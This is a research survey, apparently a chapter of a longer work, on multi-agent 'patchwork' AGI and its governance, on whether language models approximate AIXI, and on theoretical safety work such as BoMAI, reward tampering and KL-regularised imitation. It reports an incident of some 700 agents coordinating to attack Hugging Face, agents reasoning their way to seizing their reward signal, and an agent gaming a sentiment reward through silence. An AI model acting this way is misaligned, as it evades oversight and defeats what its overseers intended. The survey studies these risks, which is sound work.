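A set of services can cause harm that none of them was designed to cause. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating with each other.

Suppose two shops each use a pricing service and sell the same product, which costs $10 to buy in. They have 100 customers a week between them. If both charge $20, each sells 50 and makes $500 a week. If one shop cuts its price to $18, it wins all 100 customers and makes $800 that week, but its rival then cuts its price too. If both charge $12 from the second week on, each makes only $100 a week. Over five weeks, the shop that cut its price first makes $800 + 4 × $100 = $1,200, compared with the $2,500 it would have made if both had stayed at $20.

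Both services can learn this by trial and error. Each does what its owner wanted, but the customers pay too much. Testing either service alone might reveal nothing wrong.

Drexler's emphasis on short tasks would help here, since a service that maximised only this week's profit would cut its price. But the shops' owners decide what the services maximise, and they care about next month's profit too.

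### A patchwork of agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted safety researchers to take seriously the possibility that AGI will first appear as a patchwork. By AGI they meant AI that can do any task people routinely do. In a patchwork, a group of agents with complementary skills can do all these tasks, though no single agent can. They presented Drexler's model as a precedent and focused on what such a group would mean for safety.

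In their example, four agents produce a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find market news and company filings. A third extracts revenue and profit from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs programs to look for trends. The coordinator then combines the results. None of the four could have written the report alone. Other agents can join such a group if they follow a common protocol, a set of rules for exchanging requests and results.

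The economic argument is that the most powerful model is too expensive for most work. Suppose a company has 10,000 tasks a day and 9,500 are routine. At $1 a task, using the powerful model for everything would cost $10,000 a day. If specialised models do the routine tasks for 2 cents each, the total falls to $690, with $190 for the routine tasks and $500 for the rest.

Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to stay slightly cheaper than powerful ones, even if the powerful ones become much cheaper. But the saving could become very small. If the powerful model cost 3 cents a task, the company would pay $300 a day to use it for everything and $205 to divide the work. Saving $95 a day might not justify maintaining several models and deciding which task goes where.

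A patchwork could appear gradually, as agents gained skills, or suddenly, when somebody introduced a better coordinator. It might not need a coordinator if agents could find one another and buy the skills they lacked. If the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the system as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

### Group agents

Genewein and colleagues extend this reasoning from AGI to superintelligence. They think many AGI systems might together form a superintelligence, as people in a research institute can solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Such a superintelligence could be a group agent, meaning a group that acts as a unit and may have beliefs and goals of its own. Their example is a fully automated corporation.

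The idea of a group agent comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, and a vote shows how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose that three AI agents run a firm that buys other companies, but only if a purchase is both profitable and legal:

| | Profitable? | Legal? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
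| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the firm votes on each condition and acts on the results, it buys the company, even though two of its three agents oppose the purchase. Predicting the firm's behaviour therefore requires knowing its voting rule as well as its agents' opinions.

A group could also organise itself as a market, in which prices direct agents to the most valuable work. Genewein and colleagues cite Drexler for the idea that group agents could emerge from a market in AI services without anyone designing them. Central control is also possible. A human chief executive relies on layers of managers because she cannot talk to 50,000 employees, but an AI chief executive could exchange messages with all of them.

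### One model in many roles

The critics of MIRI who predicted a mixture of techniques in 2015 expected the parts to differ in kind, as Watson's analysers and Deep Blue's chips did. Most groups of agents in 2026 don't have such different parts. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial. Developers give the same general model different prompts (written instructions), or general agents divide the work among themselves. Such groups often get their efficiency from working in parallel.

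For example, a software company might run one copy of a model as a programmer, one as a tester and one as a security reviewer. Each copy has its own instructions and tools, but all three use the same trained network, and the tester could do the programmer's job with a different prompt. The group is organized as a set of specialists, but all its learned ability comes from one general learner. This is some evidence against the 2015 prediction, although the tools may still be special-purpose programs.

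Drexler's 2015 scheme also started with copies of one learner, but each specialist had knowledge only of its own field. A prompt does not remove knowledge, so the copy that tests software retains its knowledge of politics, chemistry and human psychology. The group therefore lacks the main protection that Drexler wanted.

Copies may also share weaknesses. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one flaw in a thousand on average, but if they are copies with the same blind spots, they may all miss the same 10 per cent.

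This arrangement may not last. Genewein and colleagues think specialisation could make agents more efficient, and that a group could use the resources it saves to specialise further. They find arguments in both directions plausible, and they do not know how much more a group of similar models can achieve than its members could separately. If real specialists turn out to be much cheaper or better, groups of agents may come to look more like the mixture people expected in 2015.

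### Rules for groups of agents

Safety work on a group of agents has to cover how they interact. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies a gap between checking that each agent is safe and showing that the whole system is. Tomašev and colleagues propose to close this gap with four layers of protection: a carefully designed market, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation by outside authorities. They hope that if one layer fails, another will still work.

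Their market would be partly closed off from the internet and the financial system. Agents could get outside data only through approved connections, and a person would check important actions before they took effect. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, who would be responsible for it and for any agents it created. An agent registered as a data analyst could access the data it needed but could not, for example, make payments.

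Before accepting a risky job, an agent would have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for costs they imposed on others. For instance, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95 per cent redundant would pay a high fee for making the database harder for other agents to search. If activity surged, automatic controls could slow particular agents or pause the whole market.

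These measures all have drawbacks. A market with no connection to the outside world would be very safe but nearly useless, and every connection that makes it useful could also let harm out. Human checks may fail if agents make more decisions than people can review. Safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but they admit that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

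Companies or governments would also have to act deliberately to create this closed market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent economies by whether people designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how easily activity crosses their boundaries. It treats a spontaneous economy with fully open boundaries as the default, which in practice means AI agents taking part in the human economy.

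Tomašev and colleagues argue that a group may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate what passes between agents more easily than they can inspect the reasoning inside one. This advantage exists only if the agents keep to the approved channels.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI agents had coordinated over several days to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), about 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated from one another. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents pursued goals none could have achieved alone.

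The incident does not refute Drexler's claim that collusion is fragile, because he was writing about systems that answer questions under conditions their designers choose. But it shows that designers have to keep checking that those conditions hold. It is also evidence that a group can act together without anyone designing it to, the possibility that most concerned Tomašev and colleagues. It does not show that the group had broad enough abilities to count as an AGI.

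Monitoring would therefore have to include groups that nobody has registered as groups. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for sets of agents that regularly solve, across many kinds of task, problems that no member can solve alone. Overseers could also map which agents communicate and look for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information. A group's abilities might grow too gradually to cross any obvious threshold, so overseers would also need to track the rate of growth.

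## Whether trained models approximate AIXI, 2023 to 2026

Most groups of AI agents in 2026 run on general models that began as networks trained to predict text, and AIXI is also built around a predictor. Some researchers therefore think that language models approximate AIXI, even though the models' developers did not derive them from it. These researchers can cite a theorem and several experiments about prediction, but they have much less evidence about how a trained system chooses its actions.

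### Better prediction is better compression

A language model assigns a probability to every symbol that might come next. Its developers train it to reduce the log loss, which is −log₂ *p* bits for each symbol, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the symbol that actually came next. The loss is one bit when *p* is 1/2, two bits when it is 1/4 and four bits when it is 1/16.

Suppose a model gives T a probability of 1/4 as the first letter of a text, H a probability of 1/2 after T, and E a probability of 1/2 after TH. Encoding THE then takes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 bits. If the model gives R only 1/16 after TH, encoding THR takes 7 bits. A model that gave all 26 letters the same probability would need 4.7 bits per letter, or about 14 for either sequence.

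Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, produces real codes about as long as these bit counts. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible letter a share as wide as its probability. The encoder keeps the first letter's share, divides it in the same way for the second letter, and so on. After THE, the remaining interval is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16 wide, and about four binary digits are enough to identify it. A receiver who has the same model can repeat the divisions and read off the letters. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) puts the code for an entire message at no more than about one bit longer than the total bit count. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

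Solomonoff induction predicts with a weighted mixture of predictors. If a predictor in a mixture has prior weight *w*, the mixture's total loss on any sequence is at most log₂(1/*w*) bits higher than that predictor's, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) sets out. A predictor with a 1,000-bit program has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the total loss of Solomonoff induction is at most about 1,000 bits higher. This difference could be a large share of the total loss on a single page of text, but it would be negligible on a whole library.

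### How training can produce a mixture

A neural network's link to Solomonoff induction comes from its training data, not from a stored list of weighted programs. If each training sequence comes from a source chosen at random with fixed probabilities, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian mixture of those sources, weighted by those probabilities.

For example, suppose half the sequences come from a two-headed coin and half from a fair one. Of every sixteen sequences, eight come from the two-headed coin and start with three heads. On average, one of the eight from the fair coin does too. Of these nine, an average of 8.5 continue with a fourth head, so the best estimate of the probability of a fourth head is 8.5/9, or about 94 per cent. Bayesian updating gives the same answer, because after three heads the two-headed coin is eight times as likely as the fair one. The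 network can learn this figure by matching the frequencies in its data, although nobody has programmed it to update probabilities.

After training, the network can adapt to a new sequence without changing its settings, because the tosses it has just read indicate which coin produced them. Researchers call this in-context learning.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which the data sources include every computable process and their weights halve with each extra bit of program length. The best predictor is then Solomonoff induction. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so the weight of each kind of text depends on how often it appears, not on the length of the program that could produce it. The training method may be right for approximating Solomonoff induction while the prior is quite different.

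### A text model that compresses images

Delétang and colleagues tested how general a language model's predictions are by using it to compress data unlike its training text. Their largest model was Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, recorded speech and small greyscale pieces of photographs, in chunks of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The standard compressors had the advantage of using the whole file at once.

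| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| LZMA2, for any kind of file | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG, for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech. By either set of figures, a model trained mainly on text compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. Its settings did not change, so it had to find the patterns within each chunk. The small network compressed text well but more than doubled the size of the images and speech. Chinchilla was larger and was trained on more varied text, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

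These percentages leave out the size of the model, which the receiver needs to decompress the data and which Kolmogorov complexity counts as part of the program. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the model and the compressed data together are about 140 times as large as the original gigabyte. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would need to compress about 950 gigabytes of Wikipedia text before it saved space compared with LZMA2.

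The sender could avoid this by supplying the short program that trains the network, and the receiver could train an identical network while decoding the file. Only the training program would then count towards the total. Delétang and colleagues describe this method but did not use it, because training a large model during both coding and decoding would take a great deal of computation. Their experiment is good evidence that a language model can predict unfamiliar kinds of data, but it does not show whether the model gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs.

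### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, made training data that was much closer to Solomonoff's prior. They generated random programs in a small language with seven instructions and recorded what the programs printed. They limited each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 printed symbols.

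If researchers kept raising these limits and collected unlimited samples, the best predictor of the data would approach Solomonoff induction. A trained network would too, if it could represent that predictor and training could find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these last two assumptions unrealistic, so they also ran experiments.

The researchers trained five network designs in three sizes, using 64 million sequences for each network. Some networks learned from random programs, and others from one of two simpler kinds of data. One of the simpler kinds came from context trees like those in the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI. Context tree weighting is the best possible predictor for this data, so the researchers could compare the networks' predictions with the best possible ones. The largest Transformer, the design used in most language models, matched context tree weighting. The largest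 LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory, came very close. Ordinary training seemed to have produced a Bayesian mixture over a large family of trees, though this family is tiny compared with the set of all programs.

The second kind of data covered fifteen tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Here the largest Transformer was clearly the best.

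Nobody can compute Solomonoff induction's predictions for the random programs, so the team used an upper limit on its loss. If a 30-bit program printed a sequence, for example, Solomonoff induction would lose at most about 30 bits on it. Every network lost less than this limit without seeing the programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the limit as loose, so beating it does not show how close the networks came to Solomonoff induction. Larger networks generally lost less, and all of them did worse on the output of longer programs.

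Transformers trained only on random programs were also slightly more accurate on the fifteen tasks than a predictor that guessed at random, so a little of what they had learned carried over. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length used in training, the Transformers failed while the LSTMs did better. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the Transformers failed because they used a fixed code for each position in a sequence and had not been trained on the codes for positions beyond 256. A different way of marking positions might have helped.

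Both experiments are early. Chinchilla is small and old by the standards of 2026, and the networks trained on random programs were far smaller. Some of the most relevant later work is theoretical and concerns what happens when training falls short of the ideal.

### What imperfect training costs

No real network reaches the lowest possible loss. In October 2026, Li and Teng proved that a network that falls only slightly short of this minimum on average can still fall very far short in a rare case.

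Suppose that one training sequence in a million starts with an opening that no other source produces, and that everything after the opening is perfectly predictable, but the network gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next 10,000 bits. This adds 10,000 bits to its loss on that sequence but only 0.01 bits to its average loss per sequence, which its developers would hardly notice. Summed over both possible values of each bit, the network's squared errors on this source total 5,000, while an ideal mixture predictor's would total at most about 14.

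Solomonoff induction's error bound grows only in proportion to *K*, the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. If a network's average loss is η bits above the minimum, Li and Teng's bound for a particular source has an extra term that grows like η × 2ᴷ. If η is 0.01 and *K* is 100 bits, this term is about 10²⁸, which makes the bound useless in practice. They also show that the bound can't be improved much for infinitely many sources.

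The extra error, averaged over the sources with their training weights, is only about as large as η. A model can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark and very badly on a rare task. If some tasks are up to *C* times as common in use as in training, the average extra error can be roughly *C* times as large. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add data for important but uncommon tasks.

Their large errors come from networks constructed to be as bad as the average loss allows, and training may not produce such networks. But developers measure average loss, and a low average loss does not rule out such networks. Good prediction is therefore weaker evidence that a model will behave like AIXI in new situations, where AIXI's generality matters most.

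*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that a computer could predict efficiently if it could efficiently estimate a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only programs that finish within a set time. This would give a practical relative of Solomonoff induction, but only if the estimates can be made efficiently.

### Learning to act without a search

AIXI has two parts, prediction and a search through possible futures. Genewein and colleagues report that the predictor could in principle take over most of the search.

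In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed one way to do this with Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own behaviour as well as its environment. If an agent has ten possible actions at each step and looks six steps ahead, it has a million sequences of actions to compare. Self-AIXI compares only the ten actions available now. It predicts what it would do after each one and how much reward would follow, then picks the action with the highest predicted reward. At first it behaves poorly, so its predictions are poor too. But each choice can be slightly better than its past behaviour, which gives it a better record from which to predict itself.

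According to Kim and Lee, the original proof that Self-AIXI eventually acts well relied on unjustified assumptions. They replaced it with a proof for a version that sometimes acts at random.

Their own agent, AIQI, goes further and has no model of its environment. It predicts only its return, a weighted total of the rewards that will follow an action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

R = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

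Here r₀ is the next reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In practice AIQI counts rewards only over a fixed number of steps, H. With two steps and a γ of 0.5, rewards of 0.84 and 0.8 give a return of 0.5 × (0.84 + 0.4) = 0.62.

AIQI then rounds the return down to one of M levels, so that it has only a few possible values to predict:

z = ⌊M × R⌋ / M

The brackets mean "round down to a whole number". With M = 4, a return of 0.62 gives 4 × 0.62 = 2.48, which rounds down to 2, so *z* is 2/4 = 0.5. The only other possible values are 0, 0.25 and 0.75.

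For each action, AIQI predicts the probability of every level of return and takes the weighted average. Suppose it gives the left lever an 80 per cent chance of 0.5 and a 20 per cent chance of 0.25, which averages 0.45. If it gives the right lever equal chances of 0 and 0.75, the average is 0.375, so it pulls the left. Occasionally it acts at random instead. It cannot learn from its latest steps immediately, because it cannot calculate a return until the last of the H rewards has arrived. It therefore uses several predictors, each learning from returns at least H steps apart.

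Kim and Lee prove that, for any ε above zero, designers can choose settings that eventually keep AIQI's expected return within ε of the best achievable. This holds with probability 1 in every environment of the chosen class. AIXI has no such guarantee for small values of ε, because it never acts at random. For an ε of 0.1 and a γ of 0.9, the proof requires at least 1,000 levels of rounding. An agent in an inescapable trap would still satisfy the guarantee, as with BayesExp.

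The theorem's main assumption, known as a grain of truth, is that AIQI's hypotheses include the true probabilities of its own returns. But those returns depend on how AIQI acts, which depends on its hypotheses.

AIQI can also go wrong when it learns from a record of someone else's behaviour. Suppose a perfect soufflé is worth 1 and an omelette is worth 0.2, but the beginners in the record ruined nine soufflés out of ten. Starting a soufflé earned them only 0.1 on average, so an agent that predicts their returns will make an omelette. AIXI could use the same record to learn how the kitchen works and then plan a soufflé without the mistakes. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even when AIXI succeeds. Language models also first learn from other people's behaviour, although developers usually then train them further on the models' own attempts.

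In experiments with rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and a 4 × 4 grid, a simplified AIQI had an advantage over the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI when both had limited computing time. AIQI could act much faster because it did not search. The Monte Carlo agent can play these games optimally, but it needs far more computation.

AIQI is closer than AIXI to much practical reinforcement learning, which often learns the value of actions directly, as DeepMind's Atari program did in 2015. This resemblance makes it more plausible that theorems about universal agents could apply to such systems, but Kim and Lee proved their theorem for AIQI's ideal predictors, not for neural networks.

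### Universal agents inside their world

The grain of truth problem is part of the larger problem of embeddedness, since AIXI cannot include itself or another AIXI in its hypotheses. In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues redefined each hypothesis as a "universe" that contains both the agent and its environment, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

Its actions can then be evidence about other agents. Suppose two copies of an AI system each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both refuse, they get 1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. An agent that treats its choice as separate from its copy's will refuse, because refusing earns more points whatever the copy does. An agent that treats its choice as evidence, and is 90 per cent sure the copy will choose the same, expects 2.7 points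 from cooperating (0.9 × 3) and 1.4 from refusing (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5), so it cooperates.

This is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what choosing it would indicate about the world. Causal decision theory, its rival, considers only the action's effects, and its supporters would say that cooperating cannot change what the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues favor the evidential theory for agents that know they are part of the world.

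They also show that a preference for simple universes favours those whose agents are similar. A second copy of a 1,000-bit program might add only a few dozen bits to the description of a universe, while an unrelated agent might add another 1,000.

Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle to let agents include one another in their hypotheses. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult the oracle themselves. It sometimes answers at random to avoid contradictions. With its help, the agents can form consistent predictions of one another. Their behaviour settles into a pattern in which each agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, some of which may still be wrong.

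A language-model agent resembles this design in that its record contains both its own actions and the replies it received, and a single network can predict both. Meulemans and colleagues therefore offer their agents as an idealised model of current systems. But they point out that developers usually treat the predictive network as a starting point and train it further, which reinforces whatever worked in the past. The ideal agent instead chooses actions by predicting a future in which other agents are also learning.

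### Finite networks in a larger world

Many of these guarantees hold only in the limit. The convergence result for random programs needs unlimited data and running time, and Kim and Lee's theorem doesn't specify how long AIQI will take to act well. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports a stronger objection from Tom Sterkenburg, who concluded in 2018 that no computable approximation can keep any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties.

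This is again because a program can print the opposite of whatever a computable predictor forecasts. Such a sequence is unlikely to occur by accident, but an opponent with a copy of a network could produce one, so the objection matters somewhat in practice in computer security and other contests.

Standard Transformers are also limited because they do a fixed amount of work for each symbol. To imitate a 1,000-step program step by step, a network might need about 1,000 layers. Shortcuts sometimes exist, and Grau-Moya and colleagues cite a result that Transformers can imitate simple machines with a fixed memory using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. A reasoning model can also write out intermediate results, which lets it run the network thousands of times before it answers. This limitation therefore matters less in 2026 than it did for the networks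 of 2024.

A fixed-size network still cannot contain an exact model of a world that includes larger computers and many other networks. This limits prediction less than it might seem to, because a mixture predicts nearly as well as the best predictor it contains, even if none of them is exactly right. Kim and Lee's guarantee for actions is more fragile, because it requires one of the hypotheses about the agent's returns to be true.

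Unlike AIXI, a deployed model usually learns only within its current context. Kim and Lee explain that the theory assumes a perfect learner and so leaves out problems such as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old skills. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning among the clear weaknesses of today's models. Some of these systems have completed jobs that took many days, so they can plan, but not reliably.

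### Built from the theory, described by it, or approaching it

There is almost no evidence that engineers built today's leading models from AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, accept that the theory has probably not been the main driver of modern AI and is still difficult to turn into algorithms that work at scale. The systems researchers have built from it, such as the Monte Carlo agent and the simplified AIQI, are small. The log loss has roots in Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory, which predates Solomonoff's work. Legg co-founded DeepMind, so the theory may have influenced what some people hoped to build, but that would not mean it supplied the method.

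There is better evidence that the theory *describes* part of what trained models do. The networks that matched context tree weighting behaved like Bayesian mixtures in the cases where this could be checked, and Chinchilla adapted to images and speech without further training. However, the theorem about mixtures applies to any collection of sources. It would describe a network that predicts only coin tosses just as well, so it doesn't show that trained models resemble AIXI in particular. To resemble Solomonoff induction specifically, a model would have to consider a very broad range of hypotheses and favor short programs, and there is much less evidence that trained models do this.

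The third claim is that models approach AIXI as they grow. Genewein and colleagues say that training on internet-scale data can count as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. Measurements of Chinchilla fit this, since versions with 1 billion, 7 billion and 70 billion parameters compressed images to 62.2, 54.7 and 48.0 per cent of their original size. But nobody knows what percentage Solomonoff induction would reach, and the improvement might stop well short of it.

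Higher scores on human tasks are also ambiguous evidence, because a model could become much better at everything people care about without becoming much more like AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that a large Transformer may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, even if AIXI starts with the same training data. AIXI is certain to do better only as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks.

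The evidence that trained models approximate AIXI is weakest for how they choose actions. By analogy with AIXI, developers would add explicit planning to an increasingly general predictor. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far today's harnesses do this, or how far reinforcement learning teaches models to plan internally. They think the theory gives some reason to expect that current methods could lead to superintelligence, but they call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive. It would be useful to test 2026 models on broader families of problems for which researchers can still calculate the best predictions and actions.

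## Safety research on general agents, in theory and in trained models, 2020 to 2026

Most safety results about AIXI concern how an agent chooses its actions, and this is where trained models' resemblance to AIXI is least clear. A small group of researchers, including Hutter and Michael Cohen, kept proving such results after 2020. By 2026, trained models were cheating on tests often enough that people could compare their behavior with the theory.

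### An agent that plans only to the end of the episode

Ring and Orseau showed in 2011 that an agent that maximises reward over a long future has a reason to seize control of the reward. In 2020, Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter proposed shortening the period over which the agent maximises reward. Their paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describes such an agent, called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence".

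BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Each session is an episode, and BoMAI picks actions to maximise only that episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0.

If the operator asks for a new cancer treatment, BoMAI could try to talk her into starting a company that would later take over the laboratory. But she can't do anything outside until she leaves the room, and by then all the rewards BoMAI is trying to maximize are fixed. Drexler's argument about translation services also relied on short tasks, but here the walls of the room enforce the limit.

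BoMAI learns partly from a second person, a mentor, who chooses the actions for whole episodes. The probability that the mentor controls an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it. Cohen and his co-authors prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so BoMAI relies on the mentor less and less often. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Both proofs assume that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, which makes the algorithm impractically slow.

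The argument about the door leaves a gap that the safety proof has to close. BoMAI might adopt the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, even if someone writes that number there after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits past experience as well as the correct one does, and more experience without tampering will never distinguish them.

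BoMAI relies on its prior to avoid models that would give it a reason to influence the outside world. Its hypotheses are programs that may use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ memory cells during one. Each program's prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. A program that tracks how the outside world responds during an episode should need extra cells. If β is 1/10, twelve extra cells reduce its weight by a factor of a trillion. According to the theorem, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will eventually plan only with models that give it no reason to influence the outside world.

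The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is thin and comes from a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, where, among the better programs, those built for larger environments used more memory. The theorem also covers only what BoMAI eventually does, which is worrying because it leaves open what BoMAI might do before then.

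BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are right. The paper describes this as a fault that people can fix by trial and error, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best case against the last answer. A flawed medical treatment that BoMAI proposed could still hurt patients after the operator left the room with it, even though BoMAI would gain nothing from the harm. The follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), describes existing designs of this type as intractable but considers tractable approximations likely to be feasible.

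### Why an advanced agent might interfere with its reward

Ring and Orseau gave their agents a device for tampering and tested whether they would use it. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) examined how an agent would come to want such a device. They argue that an agent that learns its goal from rewards can never distinguish the reward signal from what that signal represents.

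Cohen and Hutter give a simple version in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. A magic box shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows this number to an agent, which receives it as its reward. The agent's past rewards have all matched both the number on the box and the number the camera captured. To find out which number determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1, and only the hypothesis that its reward follows the camera still fits the data.

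The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks it will probably fail. Suppose the box shows 0.6 on average, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1 per cent, and running the test loses it one point of reward. Success would raise the reward by 0.4 per step. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4 points, so the agent runs the test. With 100 steps left, it doesn't run the test, because the expected gain is only 0.4 points. This is one reason Cohen still regards short planning horizons as a promising way to avoid the problem.

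The argument that tampering leads to catastrophe also depends on the agent's demand for energy. Once the agent is maximising what the camera sees, it can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who want it back. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would compete with the agent for all the energy on Earth, and would lose if it was advanced enough.

Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument. The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, and it rationally weighs what it would gain and lose by learning. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis. It loses little by testing hypotheses. An agent with many possible actions can probably achieve whatever theory does not rule out, and a sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one in a contest if winning is possible.

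The assumption about bias is the easiest to violate. An agent that has seen only chessboards can explain its rewards by the rules of chess, which are far simpler than a hypothesis about the memory of a computer somewhere on Earth. Cohen grants this, but expects agents that do useful work in the economy to have models of the physical world already. In an essay for a prize competition, he used deliberately optimistic estimates and still put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 35 per cent. His figures are judgements and do not follow from the theory.

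### Staying close to a trusted predictor

Developers have a simpler safeguard, which is to keep the trained agent close to a model that only predicts what people would write. They measure the distance by the KL divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)), summed over the actions *a*

Here π is the agent's policy and β is now the base policy, the predictor it should stay close to. If the base policy gives a reply a probability of 1 in 22,026, an agent that always gives that reply has a divergence of 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the agent might take an action that is impossible under the base policy, the divergence is infinite.

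Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this protection can fail when the base policy only imitates trusted people. Suppose a careful administrator would never delete the backups. A year of data on her behaviour can't rule out deletion, so a predictor trained on that data gives it a probability of 0.1 per cent. An agent that deletes the backups at that rate has zero divergence from the predictor, even though its divergence from the administrator is infinite.

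The main theorem makes the problem much worse. It takes Solomonoff induction as the imitator. For every program that predicts the administrator, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some event E happens for the first time, and afterwards predicts actions that maximise the agent's reward. The two agree about everything so far, so no data can change the ratio of their weights. That ratio depends only on the extra length of the second program:

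K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits

U is the utility function, which may be as simple as "add up the rewards". The third term describes a number that the program needs to search for a policy worth more than a chosen value *v*, and *d* is a small constant. When E happens, an agent can switch to near-optimal reward-seeking using at most about this many bits in total.

If the extra instructions take 100 bits, an agent that takes a million actions, each with an allowance of 0.001 bits, has a total allowance of 1,000 bits, ten times what the switch requires. More training data doesn't help much, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, such as the first day of a new year. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the trouble self-driving cars have with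 unrecorded road conditions.

They also ran an experiment in which an agent played a teacher in a written conversation and Mixtral, a freely available language model, played the student. Another program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the score became the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the base policy. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of text).

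With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many more replies. The agent used much of its 20 nats at the beginning, until both sides had fallen silent. After that, the predictor gave more silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost no more nats. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent of pairs and above the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent.

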